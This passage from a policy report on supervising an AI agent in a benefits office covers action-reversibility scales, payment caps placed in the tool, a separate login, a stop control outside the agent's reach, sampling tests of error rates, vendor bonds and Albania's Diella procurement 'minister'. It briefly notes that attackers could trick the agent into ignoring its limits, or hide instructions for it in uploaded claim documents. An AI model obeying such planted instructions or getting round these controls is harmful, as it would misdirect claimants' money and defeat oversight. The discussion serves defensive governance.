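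ExxonMobil has applied this procedure to two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do the whole job unsupervised, but a bad repair could corrupt other data, so a person approves the important steps. The other helps engineers with about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks but is only allowed to advise, because a wrong decision about underground equipment is hard to reverse. Zheng and colleagues give no error rates for either system, so the examples show how to use the procedure but not whether it prevents accidents.

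The benefits office also needs to decide which actions to allow. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, by Safin and Balta (2026) of the Bavarian state research institute fortiss in Germany, ranks actions by how hard they are to undo. At the lowest level, software only reasons about text it is given. At successively higher levels, it uses safe internal tools, reads outside sources, and writes drafts that a person can change. At the highest level, it makes payments, files final documents or changes official records.

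Safin and Balta point out that approving an action doesn't make it reversible. Money sent to a thief is equally hard to recover whether a clerk or an agent sent it. They argue that the more freely an agent acts, the less it should be able to do, because fewer people are there to correct it.

Their scale should also measure harm. An approved payment and a final refusal both belong at the top, but a mistaken refusal can leave a family without food, which is worse than the treasury losing a little money to a mistaken approval. The table shows how the office might treat the agent's main actions at first.

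| Action | Can the office undo it? | Harm if it is wrong | Starting permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search a register | Nothing to undo, unless data leak | Usually low | Alone, for open claims only |
| Ask for a missing document | Mostly | A wasted trip | Alone, once per claim |
| Approve a normal payment | Only if the money comes back | Mostly a cost to the treasury | Draft only |
| Change a bank account | Rarely in time | A family's money goes to a thief | Never alone |
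| Refuse a claim or stop a payment | The money, but not the lost months | Severe | Never alone |

The second-to-last column matters most for the agent's future permissions. Approvals are the best candidates for more autonomy because they make up most of the work and mistaken approvals rarely hurt claimants. People should continue to decide refusals even if the agent becomes very accurate.

### Caps, a separate login and a way to stop

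An instruction not to spend too much is a weak limit, since the agent may misread it or an attacker may trick the agent into ignoring it. Safin and Balta recommend putting the limit in the tool the agent uses. If the payment system rejects anything above $50, the agent can't make a larger payment even if it ignores its instructions.

If the average monthly benefit is $30, the payment system could accept at most 200 approvals a day from the agent, each for no more than $50. These limits would prevent the agent from misspending more than $10,000 a day. India caps automated payments for much the same reason. If nobody notices a fault for three days, the loss is at most $30,000, which is a lot for a district office but is known in advance.

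Safin and Balta also suggest adding a draft stage between an action and its final effect. For example, the agent could put approved payments on a list that the payment system releases at 4 p.m. each day. A reviewer can remove any payment before then. This delays payments by a few hours, which hardly matters for a monthly benefit.

The agent needs its own login. If it uses a clerk's, the logs can't show which of them acted, and cutting off the agent locks out the clerk as well. The login should open only the registers and functions that the agent needs. It could also expire every Friday unless the district manager renews it, so that if a busy manager forgets, the agent stops instead of running on unchecked. New claims may then stall on Monday morning, so existing benefits must not depend on the renewal.

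The stop control should be outside the agent, at the payment system or the login service, where the agent can't interfere with it. The manager should practise using it every month at a quiet time. Stopping the agent may leave some claims half finished, and the manager should know how many to expect before having to stop it during a fraud.

### What 300 claims without an error show

The office needs evidence about how often the agent's approvals are wrong before they take effect without a clerk. It could draw 300 of the agent's draft approvals at random and have the reviewers decide the same claims without seeing its answers. At 15 minutes each, this would take 75 hours, or a little over six days' work for both reviewers, probably spread over several weeks.

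Suppose they find no errors. If the agent's true error rate is *p*, the chance of that result is

(1 − *p*)^300

If the agent got 1 percent of approvals wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent, and at any higher error rate it would be smaller. After 300 clean cases, the office can therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that the agent gets fewer than about 1 percent of approvals wrong. Dividing three by the number of clean cases gives approximately the same limit, so 150 clean cases would show an error rate below about 2 percent.

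The agent may still make mistakes. If it approves 160 claims a day and errs in just under 1 percent of them, it makes nearly 400 mistakes in a year of 250 working days. The result also applies only to approvals like those in the sample. If the reviewers tested the agent in a quiet month, they learned little about how it handles claims after a flood.

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. If 5 percent of the claims come from people who speak a minority language, about 15 of the 300 sampled claims will be theirs. Finding no mistakes in those 15 shows only that the error rate for this group is below about 18 percent. If the agent got one in ten of their claims wrong, there would still be a 21 percent chance of finding no mistakes. The office could draw another 100 claims from this group alone, and finding no mistakes in those would lower the limit to about 3 percent.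 It can do this for a few groups but not for dozens, so it should choose those whose names, papers or living arrangements are most likely to cause errors.

The office should decide what each result will mean before anyone sees it. Otherwise a manager with a backlog will be tempted to treat two errors as close enough to a pass.

| Errors in 300 approvals | What the sample shows with 95% confidence | Decision |
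|---|---|---|
| 0 | The error rate is below about 1% | Widen: let normal approvals take effect alone |
| 1 to 6 | The rate could be above or below 1% | Hold: find the cause, then draw a new sample |
| 7 or more | The rate is above 1% | Withdraw: go back one stage |

The agent should be suspended after even one error of certain kinds, such as sending a claimant's medical record to a stranger. If its results are bad for one group, permission for that group's claims should be withheld, even if the overall results are good.

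This test is strict. An agent that errs in only 0.5 percent of cases has about a 22 percent chance of passing. A larger sample is fairer because it allows a few errors. Three errors in 775 cases also show a rate below 1 percent, but checking that many cases takes both reviewers about 16 days. If the agent fails the small test, the vendor should have to fix something before each new attempt, because an agent with an error rate of exactly 1 percent has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten tests.

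One percent may also be the wrong standard. Reviewers make mistakes too, so some of the errors they attribute to the agent will be their own. If clerks normally get 4 percent of claims wrong, insisting on 1 percent for the agent makes people wait longer for decisions that it would make better. The office could estimate the clerks' error rate by having both clerks decide the same 100 claims separately and checking where they disagree. A standard of 2 percent might then be reasonable.

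### After the agent passes

If the agent proposes 40 refusals a day and each takes ten minutes to check, the reviewers now spend six hours and 40 minutes of their combined 12 hours checking refusals. Deciding 12 random approvals from scratch takes another three hours, which leaves a little over two hours for claims that the agent can't handle. After 25 working days they have a new sample of 300, so the office can apply the same rules every five weeks.

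The World Bank suggests a check that takes even less work, an automatic alert when the pattern of results changes. If the agent normally proposes refusing 40 out of 200 claims and one day proposes refusing 70, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The cause may be harmless, such as a new eligibility rule, but the manager should suspend the agent until someone has identified it.

Safin and Balta describe a public body in which software sends incoming documents to the right department. At first, an expert had to approve every dispatch. Once accuracy improved, the designers limited expert review to cases where the software's confidence is low. This is an example of staged autonomy, but Safin and Balta don't give the error rate that justified the change. The benefits office would still need random checks, since an agent can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

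They also count these emails as reversible because the recipients can spot a misdirected document. That reasoning works well enough within one organisation, but it would not apply to a letter that the benefits agent sends to the wrong claimant.

### Guidance written for organisations with more staff

Most advice on controlling agents comes from places with plenty of engineers. In January 2026, Singapore published one of the best-known examples, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which its digital ministry describes as guidance for organisations that deploy agents (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026).

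Some of Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI suits the benefits office well. It recommends giving agents as little access as possible and limiting their ability to write to databases. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), it also recommends that people be able to override, intercept or review what an agent does. An engineer at the ministry can set up most of this once for all districts.

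Other parts need staff that the office doesn't have. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the framework divides responsibility among decision makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams, and calls for regular audits and real-time monitoring. Watching an agent around the clock takes about five people working in shifts, and the office has two. Zheng and colleagues' procedure similarly relies on risk questionnaires, trained advisers and a tracking system that ExxonMobil had run for two years.

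An international meeting on AI safety, also in Singapore, led in 2026 to ten principles for managing agents, including minimal access, traceable identity, usable logs and the ability to interrupt an agent. The participants found that good tools already exist for applying the principles borrowed from ordinary computer security, but that methods for controlling several agents at once are much less mature. They also expect some deployers to simulate attacks on the tools and connections their agents use, which takes skills a benefits clerk wouldn't usually have.

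A poorly staffed office can often replace a demanding form of supervision with a restriction:

- Instead of monitoring the agent at night, the office can run it only when a reviewer is at work.
- Instead of studying how several agents affect each other, it can use one agent and forbid it to start others.
- Instead of watching for gradual changes in what the agent remembers, it can clear the agent's memory after each claim.
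- Instead of testing every trick on the internet, it can block the open web and allow only a few government registers.

These restrictions make the agent less useful. It can't clear a backlog overnight or learn that a particular village always sends the same incomplete form. But 200 claims a day is not much work for software, so the office can give up some speed. The restrictions also don't remove every danger. A claimant can still hide instructions for the agent in an uploaded document, so the ministry or the vendor has to test for that.

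### When a sandbox is worth its cost

Regulatory sandboxes are more formal versions of the supervised trial that Kenya's central bank allowed M-Pesa. Financial technology sandboxes have cost from about $25,000 to more than $1 million. A regulator that spends $500,000 on a sandbox and admits ten firms pays $50,000 per firm, as much as the audits discussed earlier.

A regulatory sandbox can be worthwhile when an existing rule blocks a useful product and the regulator needs evidence before changing the rule. It is a poor use of staff time when the firms could legally operate anyway, because the regulator's best staff would spend months with ten cooperative companies while hundreds of others go unsupervised. The firms may also advertise their place in the sandbox as if it were an approval.

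The benefits agent doesn't need a sandbox unless the law requires a human decision on every claim. The ministry can instead run it in one of the 40 districts for three months, with the caps already described, and publish the results. If the trial goes badly, the other 39 districts won't be affected. Even if it goes well, the agent would still need a local check in each new district.

### A bond instead of a lawsuit

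When an agent causes a loss, the ministry can sue the vendor, but the case may take years and a small vendor may have no money. A bond avoids much of this delay and risk. The vendor deposits money with a local bank before the agent starts work, and the ministry can draw on it if the agent fails in a way the contract defines.

Suppose a faulty update overpays 160 people a day by $10 each, and nobody notices for ten working days. The payments stay below the $50 cap, so the payment system accepts them. The ministry loses $16,000 and shouldn't try to recover most of it from poor families. Correcting 1,600 claims takes another 400 hours. A $25,000 bond would cover the lost money and probably the wages of the extra clerks.

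The bond also gives the vendor a strong reason to test its updates. Even if the ministry collected only half the time it should, the vendor would expect to lose $12,500 for a serious failure. If the vendor instead faced a fine that it had a 2 percent chance of paying, as in the earlier lender example, parliament would have to set the fine at $625,000 to match that expected loss.

The trigger for a claim on the bond should be something an outsider can verify, such as seven errors in a random sample of 300, and the national audit office should confirm that it has been met. A ministry that judged its own claim might be tempted to treat the bond as income.

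If borrowing costs 10 percent a year, tying up $25,000 in a bond costs the vendor $2,500 a year, which it will probably add to the price. A small local firm may be unable to raise the money. Insurance would require less money upfront, and an insurer might insist on tests before offering cover. But the experts in Singapore found that methods for pricing agents' failures are still immature, so insurers may charge a lot or refuse. An insured vendor also has less reason to be careful unless it pays the first part of every loss.

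Neither arrangement helps a claimant who has to wait for the ministry and the vendor to finish arguing. The office should correct the payment first and recover the cost afterwards.

### Officials' own chatbots

These limits apply only to the agent that the ministry bought. A reviewer with 40 refusals to check may paste a claimant's letter into a free chatbot on their phone and ask for a summary. The office then has no log of what the reviewer shared and no contract with the chatbot company, and it doesn't know whether the summary left something out.

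Reviewers who ask a chatbot for help could also undermine the sample. The test of 300 approvals works because the reviewers form their own view, and a chatbot may misread a document in the same way as the agent, especially if both run on the same model. If reviewers missed half of the agent's errors because of the chatbot, a clean sample would show only that the true error rate was below about 2 percent.

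A ban is nearly impossible to enforce on personal phones. The World Bank warns that locking a government into one platform encourages staff to use other tools unofficially, which suggests that they do so mainly because the official tool is missing or bad. An approved assistant for two reviewers costs little. The office also needs a one-page rule, simple enough for staff to remember, that forbids entering names or medical details into unapproved tools and using any AI to decide a sampled claim. Few lower-income governments in the bank's survey had even this much.

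### Albania's AI "minister"

Albania's government has made an ambitious promise to replace weak institutions with software. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, a virtual assistant, would be the minister for public procurement. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) describes its job as assessing every bid independently and objectively. Rama said public tenders would become "100% free of corruption".

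*AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) reports that 30 former high officials were prosecuted and ten convicted in corruption cases. When officials take bribes, it is tempting to hand their decisions to an AI system, which can't benefit from a bribe.

In practice, Diella doesn't appear to decide any tenders. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government publication, reports a 2026 speech in which Rama said the state was ready to start building the new procurement system and Diella was still being prepared for its role. The agency's summary adds that humans will continue to make the decisions. The starting date is unclear. In Abc News' *“Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj* (2026), the economy minister promises AI in procurement within the autumn, but the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja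 Ibrahimaj* gives autumn of the following year.

The president's decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella, according to the Tirana Times and the German broadcaster DW. But as prime minister, he is a poor independent check on software meant to police his own government's contracts. The government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable. Lutfi Dervishi, an Albanian political scientist quoted in Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister*, said after the announcement that there was no information about how Diella works. He also warned that a corrupt system could feed it manipulated data.

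The agency that built Diella is under investigation. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior agency officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Prosecutors have charged the director and deputy director but had not indicted anyone by August. The suspect tenders do not include Diella's development. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) also covered the investigation in September, on the project's first anniversary.

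Bid-scoring software might have been little help against the suspected scheme, which prosecutors found. They suspect that criminals kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him so that he would withdraw his appeals against more than a dozen tenders. The software's data would show only that a company had dropped its complaints. Whoever controls the technical specifications can also favour a bidder before the scoring starts.

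Albania's procurement had apparently improved before Diella was involved. Rama said that contracts awarded by direct negotiation, without advance notice, fell from 31 percent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 percent in 2025. These are his government's own figures, and he was defending its record. A tender announced in advance can also be rigged. Still, a rule requiring competition is simple enough for a clerk to check.

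The most useful part of the plan seems to be the automatic collection of company records. The system would fetch them from more than 40 public registers, so companies would no longer have to collect certificates for each bid. This task is mostly reading, so it belongs low on Safin and Balta's scale, although an outdated register could wrongly disqualify a bidder and someone would have to correct the error quickly. The government could also run Diella on old tenders, including those in which courts have convicted officials, and publish how many suspicious ones it flags. Until Diella does well on such a test, it should send its warnings to an official outside the agency that built it, and people whom a court can hold responsible should decide the awards.
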